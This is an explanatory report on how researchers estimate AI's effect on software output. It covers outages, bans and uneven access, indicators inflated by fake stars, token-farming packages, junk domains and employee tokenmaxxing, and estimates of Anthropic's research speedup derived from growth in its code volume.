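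Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that Italian companies more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse on the stock market during Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT than less exposed ones. Lost output can't explain a gap that large. If a company is worth fifteen years of profits, losing all its profits for four weeks would cut its value by about 0.5%. Investors must have feared a much longer ban, or sold for other reasons.

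### Service outages

An outage also takes a tool away for reasons unrelated to its users. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used ChatGPT outages to study the stock market in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* They found eight major outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*. The drop came about half an hour after an outage began, which suggests that people were using ChatGPT to digest news rather than to place orders.

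This is good evidence that investors depended on ChatGPT. Many were using it at the time, and they couldn't replace it within the hour. The same method would work on public commits, which have exact timestamps.

The drop in output during an AI outage doesn't measure the long-run gain from AI. Suppose a developer plans to work with a coding agent from two o'clock until four, and the agent goes down. They answer emails instead and write the code from four until six. Their commits fall by 100% during the outage but don't fall over the whole day, and neither figure measures the gain. An outage can overstate the gain, because someone who has organised their job around a tool is worse off for a few hours without it than someone who never had it. It can also understate the gain, because a programmer who can switch from Claude Code to Codex in a minute may lose almost nothing, even if both tools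 help a great deal.

There are also few outages to study. In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He found only 21 full ChatGPT outages that overlapped with US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. In software, an outage can stop the AI tool and the recording of output at the same time. GitHub (2026) reported that one failure in early February took down both Copilot's coding agent and GitHub Actions, so automatic releases would have dropped that evening even if nobody had been using AI.

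### Uneven access

Companies often launch AI tools in some places before others. *Impact of the Availability of Chat-GPT on Software Development Activity* (Quispe and Grijalba, 2024) compared 120 countries where OpenAI offered ChatGPT at launch with 27 where it didn't. It found that GitHub pushes, repositories and active developers per head rose more in the countries with access.

Their data end in March 2023, so they cover only the first four months after ChatGPT's release. The countries without access, such as China, Russia and Iran, also differ from the rest in many ways. Russia, for example, had invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and many of its programmers had left. People in countries without access also get around the restrictions. An earlier version of *Who is using AI to code?* estimated that by December 2024 AI was writing 15.4% of new Python functions in Russia and 11.7% in China,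 compared with 30.1% in the US.

Copilot allowed a neater comparison because at launch it supported Python but not R, a programming language people use for similar work. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation* (Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer, 2024) matched 1,187 Python packages with the same number of R packages. After October 2021, commits to the Python packages rose by 28% to 40% relative to the R packages, depending on the method. Compared with the Python packages' own earlier years instead, the rise was 20% to 27%.

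These figures are probably too high. Demirer and colleagues found that people who adopted autocomplete made 36% more commits. By the dilution formula, adopters would need to have produced 78% of baseline output for all commits to rise by 28%, and 56% for a 20% rise. Those shares are high for a tool that people could subscribe to only from mid-2022. Python was also at the centre of the boom in machine learning, which may explain part of the difference. The study ends in late 2022, because ChatGPT then gave R programmers an AI assistant too. It would be hard to find a comparison group without AI for a similar study of 2026.

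Companies can compare employees who have started using a new tool with those who haven't yet. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) makes this comparison among tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft. Those who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted through the four months of the study. The researchers had usage logs for everyone, whereas studies of public data have to treat anyone who leaves no trace of AI use as a non-user.

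All of these engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding a newer tool to an older one. Engineers who had been merging more code were also more likely to try Copilot CLI, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would overstate its effect. Microsoft also sells Copilot, which gives it a reason to report a large gain, though it could have picked a more impressive number if it wanted good publicity.

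### Comparing more and less exposed groups

When everyone gets a tool on the same day, researchers can rank groups by how much AI should affect them and check whether the most exposed groups changed the most. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared Stack Overflow, where programmers ask each other questions, with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics sites, where ChatGPT was less useful. Posts on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6% relative to the other sites.

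*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) ranks 30 programming languages by how many questions people had asked about them before ChatGPT. AI models should answer questions about popular languages better, and questions about those languages tended to fall the most. But popularity accounts for only 23% of the variation in decline between languages. Popular languages also had more old questions with good answers, which could have reduced the need for new ones without any AI. Even if people are asking a chatbot instead, that doesn't show they finish their work sooner.

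Comparing groups that are more and less exposed to AI measures only the difference in its effect between them. If AI raised the output of the most exposed developers by 40% and everyone else's by 30%, the comparison would show an effect of 10 percentage points.

AI can also reduce the output of the less exposed group. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) reports that after Copilot's launch, core contributors to open-source projects made fewer commits than other contributors and reviewed more pull requests. If newcomers go from 100 commits to 110 while core contributors go from 100 to 90 because they are reviewing more, comparing the two groups gives an effect of 20 commits, although the total number of commits hasn't changed.

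Researchers disagree about who gains from AI. Bonabi and colleagues found the largest productivity gains among novices. Ye (2025), in *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, studied open-source projects run by US public companies and found that coding productivity rose among senior developers, while juniors created more valuable projects. The studies cover different tools and people, so both could be right, but it would be unwise to use either group as an unaffected baseline for the other.

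### Timing and placebo tests

If AI is causing a rise in a data series, the series should move soon after a better tool comes out. *Who is using AI to code?* found jumps in AI-written code after the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. This evidence is fairly convincing because the study measured AI use directly.

Matching a jump to an AI release is much less convincing for a total such as new apps. Suppose companies release one notable model or tool a month, and an analyst accepts any jump in the three weeks after a release as a match. About 70% of jumps would then match by chance. New iPhone apps per month rose by only about 4% between the second quarter and the second half of 2025, although Claude Code had just become widely available and Codex did so in October. They then rose by about half in early 2026. An analyst could credit Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November, or the slow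 spread of the earlier tools. The test is more convincing if the analyst names the release and the expected delay in advance, or checks whether only that tool's users changed, as Demirer and colleagues did.

A placebo test applies the same method to a case where the effect should be zero. Kreitmeir and Raschky pretended that Italy's ChatGPT ban had started a week earlier, and then that it had started before Easter 2022, and found no effect either time. Demirer and colleagues applied their method to tools without AI.

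Anyone can do a rough placebo test on the iPhone baseline by checking how far off it would have been in 2018. Assuming that the year's count would equal 2017's would have been wrong by 35%, because Appfigures' total fell from 731,000 to 474,000 for reasons unrelated to AI. Appfigures' 24% rise in 2025 is smaller than that error, so on its own it is weak evidence that anything unusual happened. The 84% rise in early 2026 is more than twice the 2018 error, so an ordinary swing is a much less likely explanation.

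### Common mistakes

People often see a break in a trend where there is none. On an ordinary chart, a series that doubles every year looks flat and then very steep, and the steep part seems to have begun recently whichever year the chart ends. On a logarithmic scale, steady percentage growth is a straight line, so a real change in the growth rate shows up as a bend.

Another mistake is to choose the start date after seeing the data. Appfigures' total of 557,000 new apps in 2025 is 31% higher than in 2023, 13% higher than in 2020 and about 44% lower than in 2016. Fixing the dates in advance avoids this mistake, but the result then applies only to those dates. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) rules out a fall of more than 3.4% in the first six months, but all the large changes in its data come later.

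Money and enthusiasm can also raise output without raising productivity, as Gallagher and Dimmendaal suspected had happened with popular Python packages about AI. If investors pay for 20 developers where there used to be 10, and releases double, releases per developer haven't changed. Output per contributor is a better measure than total output, and output per hour worked would be better still, though outsiders rarely have data on hours.

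Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by adjusting for something that AI itself caused. Much of the growth in iPhone apps may come from first-time publishers. An analyst who holds the number of publishers fixed will find a smaller rise and might conclude that AI did little. But if the new publishers could publish only because AI wrote the code, the adjustment removes most of AI's effect. The adjusted figure could show whether existing developers became faster, but not whether AI increased the number of apps.

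## How indicators are gamed and polluted

Three things can raise a count without any real gain in output, and they look the same on a chart. Gaming means changing a number without changing what people use it to measure, such as splitting one package into ten because a bonus depends on the count. Pollution comes from people who don't care about the number, such as criminals who upload malware to a package registry to steal passwords. Honest behaviour can also change because somebody is watching. A team whose manager tracks releases may start publishing fixes every week instead of every quarter. Users get the fixes sooner, but the team hasn't written more of them.

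The remedy depends on what distorted the indicator. An analyst can often filter out pollution because junk tends to have recognisable features, but people gaming a number will adapt to the filter. If people have honestly changed their habits, there is nothing to filter out, and the analyst has to accept that each release now represents less work than before.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

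In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical relationship tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", follows a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued in the 1970s that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor.

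Most public indicators started out fairly safe from gaming because nobody's pay or reputation depended on them, but publicity can change that. Once journalists treat an AI tool's share of commits as a score, the tool's vendor has a new reason to add attribution markers to commits by default.

### Bought GitHub stars

GitHub users can "star" a project to bookmark it or show appreciation, and many people treat the number of stars as a sign of quality. Merchants sell stars in batches of 50 or 100. Startups buy them to impress investors, developers to improve their CVs, and criminals to make malware look trustworthy.

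*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns that sellers of fake stars find hard to avoid. It looked for accounts that starred a single project and then went quiet, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that kept starring the same projects within the same 30 days. It found about 6 million suspicious stars and 18,617 projects that had probably run a campaign to get them.

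Public data can't prove that any particular star is fake, so the detection method was checked indirectly. By January 2025, 90% of the suspected projects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. The method also detected 81% of the projects in a known malware campaign.

Fake stars made up only about 2% of the total, too few to distort a count of all stars. But in July 2024, about one in six projects that gained at least 50 stars that month had run a fake-star campaign. An analyst who counted only projects with at least 50 new stars, to exclude junk, would still have included a lot of it. The filter would also have favoured AI, which was the largest category apart from spam among the surviving projects that the researchers examined.

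It helps to check stars against a measure that is harder to buy, such as how many other packages depend on a project's packages. About 70% of the packages published by projects suspected of buying stars had no other package depending on them.

### Packages made to earn crypto tokens

People can also fake the number of packages that depend on another package when a higher number earns them money. The tea.xyz project rewards open-source developers with cryptocurrency, based partly on how much other software uses their packages. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* describes how people exploited these rewards on npm, the JavaScript registry. They automatically published useless packages that depended on one another in circles, each with a file linking it to a cryptocurrency wallet.

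On 24 October 2025, researchers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, introduced a detection rule that looked for the wallet file, copied code, predictable names and circular dependencies. By 12 November they had found more than 150,000 junk packages. Earlier reports had identified roughly 80,000 from 18 accounts, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign*. Anyone who subtracted only those 80,000 from npm's total would still have counted nearly half the junk packages.

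Adding 150,000 fake projects could easily swamp a smaller registry's figures. PyPI (2026) reported 700 to 800 new projects a day, so that many fakes would equal about 200 days of normal growth.

### Malware counts

Subtracting known malware from a registry's total is an unreliable correction because published malware counts differ so much. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware at the Gate* gives more than 454,600 new malicious packages in 2025. ReversingLabs, another security company, found just over 10,000, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026).

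Different definitions probably explain most of the gap between Sonatype's and ReversingLabs' totals. Sonatype's report describes a single account that published more than 150,000 bad packages within days, according to SC Media's *Open source malware surges in 2025*. ReversingLabs can't have counted those packages, since its total is far smaller.

One company's figures can also be hard to compare over time. Sonatype (2026) identified 21,764 malicious packages in the first quarter of 2026, about 80% below its quarterly average for 2025. But its running total rose by about 113,600 between its *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) and its first-quarter report. The gap between these figures may arise because the earlier total starts in 2019 and the later one in 2017. Using the registries' own records doesn't fully solve the problem, because PyPI's count of malware reports includes duplicates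 when several researchers report the same package (*Inbound Malware Volume Report*, 2023).

### Domain registrations

Pollution distorts growth only if it grows at a different rate from everything else. Let j be the junk share of the baseline, g the growth factor of genuine items and h the growth factor of junk. The total then grows by the factor

G = (1 − j)g + jh.

If junk and genuine output grow at the same rate, the junk has no effect on the growth rate of the total. But if a tenth of the baseline is junk, and the junk triples while genuine output stays flat, the total rises by 20%.

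Many new domain names are registered for malicious use. The consulting firm Interisle (2026) took the 85 million generic domains created in 2025 (those with endings such as .com and .top, not country endings such as .uk) and matched them against lists that security companies use to block dangerous sites. By May 2026, 8.5 million of them, or 10%, were on a blocklist. Interisle estimates the true share at about 20%, because blocklists miss many domains and some criminals wait months before using theirs. In January 2025 the total number of generic domains grew by a net 408,000, but 723,000 of the domains created that month later ended up on blocklists.

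karl (2026), writing on an ICANN mailing list, compared blocklists to hearsay because a listing doesn't document what anyone did with the domain. That is a good reason not to accuse an individual owner, but it matters less for a rough total. Domain Name Wire's *What percentage of new domain registrations are for malicious purposes* (2026) reports that another firm, WhoisXML API, estimates the share at about a quarter.

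Discounts can also inflate the number of new registrations. Interisle cites a study which found that each dollar off the price was associated with a 49% rise in malicious registrations. One solution is to count only .com, where about 5% of new domains were malicious, compared with 35% for .top. Another is to count only domains whose owners renew them after a year. Criminals rarely renew, but this method delays the result by a year.

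### Employees climbing AI leaderboards

AI companies usually measure use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In early 2026, several large companies ranked staff on dashboards by the number of tokens they used. According to Gergely in *The Pulse*, 85,000 Meta employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, which would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices.

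Some AI use was "tokenmaxxing", or using AI to raise one's token count. A Microsoft engineer admitted to having AI prototype features and then throwing them away, and to asking it questions that the documentation would have answered faster. Salesforce staff could see each other's spending, and many aimed for slightly above the average, which would keep raising the average if everyone did it.

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that some developers gave AI agents pointless tasks to climb an internal ranking called Kirorank, which Amazon dropped in May. The usage totals didn't reveal the gaming, which came out because employees talked to journalists and because, at Meta, colleagues could read each other's prompts.

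In October, Terk Terkowitz, a senior Amazon engineer, introduced a memo that called such measures "deeply flawed" but said they still correlated well with the results that matter. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) also reports the argument that the teams using AI most are delivering more. That may be true, but Amazon's measures of output include code changes and reviews, and heavy AI use can raise both without improving the product.

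Shopify used a similar ranking with fewer problems. It renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard", and its head of engineering asked the heaviest users what they were making. Their answers were much harder to fake than a token count. Developers also tried new tools because of the dashboard, so some of the rise in use was genuine, even though tracking prompted it.

Tokenmaxxing also makes customer spending on AI a weaker measure, even though spending looks hard to fake. It increased the revenue of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026). The effect was probably modest. Gergely guessed that Meta's discounted bill could still exceed $100 million, but $100 million is less than 2% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined monthly revenue at the time.

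### Who gains from a high or a low number

Companies that sell AI gain most obviously from high numbers. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 of tokens, and most of those tokens would run on chips like Nvidia's. Some customers also invest in AI companies. According to *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026), Anthropic's rising valuation accounted for nearly half of Amazon's profits in one recent quarter. A manager who pushed for an expensive tool wants to show that it worked. Domain sellers earn money from bulk buyers, and security companies can sell more if malware seems widespread.

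Some people benefit when AI's productivity gains look small, such as managers who want to cut the AI budget. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, reports that Uber limited staff to $1,500 of tokens a month soon after one of its executives said the productivity gains weren't clear. Employees who finish a day's work by noon may keep quiet about it, in case their employer gives them more work or dismisses a colleague. A company may also play down how much AI speeds up its research if a higher figure would bring stricter safety rules. Well-known sceptics have reputations to protect, just as enthusiasts do.

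This is mainly useful for deciding what to check, and none of it makes a number wrong. For example, a reader could check whether a vendor chose a flattering start date or a sceptic ended the chart before the recent rise.

### Whether a securities filing is more reliable than a blog post

Anthropic's figure of over 90% for AI-written code comes from a prospectus. In the US, people who buy shares in an offering can sue over a materially false or misleading prospectus without proving that the company intended to deceive them. If the claim were in a blog post, they would generally have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. Lawyers and auditors also review a prospectus before investors see it.

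The law makes the number itself more reliable. If a company states in its prospectus that AI wrote 90% of its code, its records very probably show about 90%. The law gives much less protection against a true number that people misread. A company can get into trouble for leaving out a fact that makes its statement misleading, but it doesn't have to choose the most informative measure, so it can report the share of code that AI wrote instead of a productivity gain.

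Liability for what they file may push companies towards less informative figures. Companies can use logs to prove how many lines an AI wrote, but estimating how much faster engineers work takes judgement, so a cautious lawyer might cut the estimate. Consistency is probably the more useful advantage of filings. The US regulator's 2020 guidance asks companies to define the measures they publish and to disclose changes in how they calculate them, which bloggers rarely do.

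### When a fall means that a rule changed

Platforms' defences against junk change the data. PyPI stopped accepting new users and projects on 20 May 2023 because of a surge in malware, according to Cyble's *Over 45 thousand users fell victim to malicious PyPI packages*. The suspension would lower the count of new packages even if developers were just as productive. arXiv's cap on submissions distorts counts of papers in the same way. Meta, Uber and AT&T have limited how much AI their staff can use, according to Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026), so a fall in token use at these companies wouldn't show that people find AI less useful.

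According to Trent's *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (2026), Dependabot, a GitHub tool that opens pull requests to update a project's components, now waits before proposing a new version. The delay should cause a one-off dip in automated pull requests.

Removals can also create a false upward trend. Suppose 1,000 genuine and 500 junk projects appear every month, and the platform takes six months to find and delete the junk. Someone who downloads the current list will see 1,000 projects for each older month and 1,500 for each of the latest six, a false 50% rise. Blocklists can cause the same error. By May 2026, security companies had had 16 months to catch domains from January 2025 but only five to catch those from December 2025, so removing listed domains misses more of the recent junk.

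An analyst can avoid this error by saving a copy of the data every month and comparing months at the same age, for example by counting how many of each month's projects still exist 90 days later. Marking every known rule change on the chart also helps.

### A checklist for judging a series

An analyst can catch most of these problems by asking how much money or effort it takes to add one more unit, who holds the data, whether anyone is paid or ranked on the number, and whether a second measure, closer to the final user, gives a similar result.

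| Series | Cost of adding one | Who holds the data | Who benefits from a higher count | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub stars | A small payment | GitHub, with a public record | Startups, job seekers, criminals | Other projects that use the code |
| New packages | Almost nothing | The registry, with a public list | Token farmers | Use by unrelated, older projects |
| New domains | Usually a few dollars | Domain sellers and ICANN | Domain sellers | Renewals after a year |
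| Employees' tokens | A short prompt, at the employer's expense | The employer | Ranked staff, AI companies | Features that customers use |
| New iPhone apps | A yearly fee and Apple's review | Apple, with outside trackers | Apple, to some extent | Ratings and continued use |
| US output per hour | Nobody can simply add to it | The government | Politicians, indirectly | Output estimated from incomes |

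When a package or a paper took days to write, the effort kept most junk out. AI removes much of that effort, so counts of packages and papers become less reliable just as people start using them to measure AI's effect.

The near-doubling of new PyPI packages in March 2026 is an example of how to apply the checklist. Gallagher and Dimmendaal's count of just over 25,000 is about right, since PyPI's own daily figure implies 22,000 to 25,000 a month. But publishing a new package takes almost no effort, so we can't tell from the count how many of the packages are useful.

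Downloads are a poor second measure because automated traffic inflates them. A better one is the number of packages from March 2026 that still exist six months later and that an older project with a different owner has started using. The same count for March 2025 gives a fair comparison. If the number also nearly doubled, the surge was probably real. If it stayed flat, most of the extra packages were junk or software that nobody else needed, though some could still be useful to the people who wrote them.

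## What a company's code output says about its research speed

Outsiders can't measure how fast an AI company's research is going, so they try to infer it from how much code the company writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its October stock-market filing put the daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 average, according to Amplifying (2026). Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain, but Kwa argues it still implies that the company's researchers more than doubled their total output.

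### What the two figures count

The eightfold figure counts lines of merged code. Anthropic divides the total by the number of active contributors, counting anyone who wrote some of that code in the previous twelve months. The result is a mean, so a few people running many agents could raise it a lot, although Anthropic attributes it to "the typical engineer".

The article also uses inconsistent baselines, comparing 2026 with 2021–2025 in its opening and with 2024 in a later passage. Output per person was flat from 2021 to 2024, so using 2024 alone or all four years gives the same baseline. Including 2025 would raise it, because output was already rising by then.

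Growth alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 8 and 45. Code per person was 2.5 times the baseline in the fourth quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Repeating the second quarter's growth rate would have brought it to 11 by the third quarter, and repeating the first quarter's faster rate would have brought it to about 19. To reach 45, it would have had to grow 5.6-fold in that quarter.

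A wider definition of code could explain much of the jump. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) that AI wrote about half of the lines Anthropic merged. If the count included everything useful, such as scripts that somebody runs once, AI's share was probably closer to 90%. If people wrote 100 lines by hand, those lines would be half of 200 merged lines or a tenth of 1,000 total lines, so the wider count would be five times as large. Counting 2024's code the same way would cancel part of this difference, since people wrote throwaway scripts then too. "Code volume" could refer to either count.

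### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Kwa aims to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total effective output in coding and all other work. An uplift of 2 means AI is as useful as having every researcher work twice as fast at all their tasks.

Kwa assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, which is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable. The rest went on things like planning experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. Kwa also assumes that AI speeds up only the coding, and that researchers divide their time to produce the most research.

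With an elasticity of substitution of one, the calculation is short. If code output grows by a factor M, coding's share of the time was c, and the amount of other work stays the same, the uplift is

U = M^c = 8^0.5 = 2.83.

For other elasticities, Kwa uses the same constant-elasticity formula for a person's gain as Cunningham, with k as the coding speedup:

U^(σ − 1) = (1 − c) + c × k^(σ − 1).

Anthropic hasn't published k. It has published M, which depends both on how fast people code and on how much of their time they now spend coding. In the model, coding's share of the time changes by the factor k^(σ − 1) ÷ U^(σ − 1). Multiplying that by k gives

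M = k^σ × U^(1 − σ).

With M = 8 and c = 0.5, anyone can choose a value of σ and solve the two equations for k and U. If σ = 2, for example, the first equation becomes U = 0.5 + 0.5k and the second becomes k² = 8U, so k = 4.8 and U = 2.91.

| Elasticity σ | Coding speedup k | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75 |
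| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

Kwa says that Claude checked the mathematics but that no second person did. Solving the equations again gives the same values.

The uplift is nearly the same whether coding and other work are complements or substitutes, because two effects cancel out. If they are complements, people need much more of the other work to make use of extra code, so they would produce eight times the code only if coding had become enormously faster. That would leave them most of the day for everything else. If they are substitutes, coding is only four or five times faster, but people spend nearly all day on it.

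This cancelling is a coincidence of the number eight. When σ is close to one, the change in the natural logarithm of U is about

c(1 − c) × [(ln M)² ÷ 2 − ln M] × (σ − 1).

The part in square brackets is zero when M is about 7.4 and only 0.08 when M is 8. The elasticity matters much more at other values of M.

The uplift also depends heavily on how much of their time researchers spent coding before AI. It is 1.9 if they spent 30% and 4.3 if they spent 70%. Kwa assumed half for simplicity and says a more thorough analysis should vary the share.

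The eightfold figure also limits how low the elasticity can be. If the elasticity were zero, code output could at most have doubled, because the other work would hold it back. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between stages of software production. At that value, coding at Anthropic would have to be about 270 times faster to produce an eightfold increase, which is absurd. Either research is more flexible than the software pipeline they studied, or many of the extra lines are worth less than the model assumes.

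### From researcher uplift to AI research speedup

AI research speedup is the factor by which AI raises the pace of AI progress itself. It is smaller than researcher uplift because progress also depends on computing power, which researchers need for experiments. Kwa uses a rule from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the pace of research is proportional to

U^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

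With the same computing power, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. That may be why Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a doubling, even if its researchers were already producing more than twice as much.

Even 1.77 is probably too high for AI progress as a whole. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies the rule only to better algorithms, which it credits with about two thirds of AI progress. The other third comes from training models on more computing power, which faster researchers don't provide. An uplift of 2.83 then gives

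(2/3) × 1.77 + 1/3 = 1.51.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent progress came from computing power, which would lower the figure to about 1.4. Greenblatt considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the speedup in algorithms between 1.4 and 2.1.

Some people think labour and computing power are complements, so extra labour eventually stops helping. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a formula based on this view, under which even unlimited AI labour would make software progress only about 30 times faster. At an uplift of 2.83, the same formula makes progress roughly 1.6 times faster, so the disagreement matters much less now than it would at much higher uplifts.

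### Objections to the eightfold figure

Kwa's calculation assumes that a line of code in 2026 does as much as a line did before 2025, but AI often writes more lines for the same job. Kwa's central estimate, from ten developers in the trial by Becker and colleagues, is that changes were 1.83 times as long with AI (interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code and an uplift of about 2.1.

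Kwa replies that wordier code can't explain most of the rise. By the end of 2025, AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code, and output per person was 2.5 times the baseline. Output per person then rose another 3.2-fold, although Kwa has heard that newer models aren't much wordier. Even if the entire earlier rise was padding, the later one implies an uplift of 1.8. The weak point, which Kwa acknowledges, is that people who no longer have time to read the code may not notice it getting longer.

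AI probably also speeds up low-stakes code, such as a script for one chart, more than code where a mistake could ruin a training run. In Kwa's second model, low-stakes code gets the full speedup and high-stakes code gets only its cube root (for example, 27 times and 3 times). The uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. The model's formula for the value of code doesn't quite match its formula for dividing researchers' time, but making them consistent gives 2.4 to 2.8, which doesn't affect Kwa's conclusion.

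Much of the new code may be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to diagram how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Anthropic also reports that Claude does work nobody would otherwise have done, such as more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that an engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Those fixes made a common error a thousand times rarer, so such work can be useful.

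Kwa answers that the model already allows for extra code being worth less and less, at least when the elasticity is low. People also wouldn't do a task if it were worthless. If AI makes someone 25 times faster at a task, they should do it only if each line is worth at least 1/25 as much as a line of their core work, which is a very low minimum.

The strongest published dissent comes from Nate Rush, who commented on a draft of Kwa's note. Rush agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible, but thought Kwa had changed his mind too much because of one measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, there is about 2.5 times as much useful code. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of 1.6 and a research speedup of about 1.3. Rush also worried about which people the figure covers, and wrote that at this stage "no single metric is going to tell us what's going on fully".

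Researchers may also spend more time coding than is good for their research, because writing code with AI is fun. Kwa doesn't put a number on this, but the effect could be large. Suppose the elasticity is one, and a researcher goes from spending 50% of their time coding to 80% and produces eight times as much code. They then do only 40% as much of everything else, so their uplift is √(8 × 0.4) ≈ 1.8, while the formula would have given √8 ≈ 2.8.

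Changes in the number of contributors could also be misleading. If salespeople started merging a little code, they would lower the average, and if occasional contributors stopped, the average would rise. Kwa thinks a large drop in occasional contributors is unlikely. Averaging is a more serious problem. If nine people doubled their code output and a tenth produced 62 times as much, average output would rise eightfold. Taking the square root for each person and then averaging gives an uplift of 2.1, compared with 2.8 for the square root of the average.

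The number of pull requests has grown more slowly than the number of lines of code. In early 2026 Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* reported that merged pull requests per engineer had risen by 67%, at about the time that lines per person had risen 2.5-fold. Kwa's formula gives an uplift of 1.3 from the pull requests and 1.6 from the lines. The 1.3 is too low if each pull request now contains more useful work, and the 1.6 is too high if the lines are padded.

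The uplift could also be higher than Kwa's estimate, because Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI makes the other work just 1.3 times faster, the uplift rises from 2.8 to 3.2. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, the company's best model at the time, as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR had earlier judged that another Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

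Greenblatt's own guess for Mythos was an uplift of about 1.55, while Kwa's central estimate, after weighing the objections, is about 2.5. The 0.55 rule converts these to research speedups of 1.3 and 1.7, so the estimates differ much less for research speed than for uplift.

### Applying the formula to 45

The same method applies to the third-quarter figure, though neither Kwa nor METR has published this calculation. The last column uses Greenblatt's assumption that better algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress.

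| Elasticity σ | Coding speedup | Researcher uplift | Speedup by the 0.55 rule | Speedup if algorithms are two thirds of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 550× | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 45× | 6.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 23× | 12.2 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The uplift now depends heavily on the elasticity. Across these elasticities, it stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 for an eightfold increase in code output, but it ranges from 3.7 to 12.2 for a 45-fold increase. Since nobody outside Anthropic knows the elasticity, the 45-fold figure is less informative about research speed than the eightfold one.

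METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With an elasticity of one, that speedup corresponds to about 10 times the code by the 0.55 rule, or 22 times if algorithms are two thirds of progress. On that reading, the 45-fold figure overstates the growth in useful code by a factor of two to four.

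That comparison is rough, because METR's figure covers a year and the filing's covers one quarter. Applying the 0.55 rule to each of the four quarters gives speedups of 1.3, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.8, which happen to average 1.9. This is also weak confirmation, because METR tentatively attributes only about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and code written in the third quarter can hardly have affected many of the models that METR assessed by October. METR's interval is also compatible with anywhere from 4 to 42 times as much code.

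The jump between quarters is a better reason to distrust the figure of 45. If it measured the same thing as the figure of 8, researcher uplift rose from 2.8 to 6.7 in three months, making Anthropic's researchers 2.4 times as productive. Meanwhile, the company reported that people couldn't review code as fast as AI produced it. It is more likely that the filing counts more kinds of code, or that agents now produce many lines that add little to the research.

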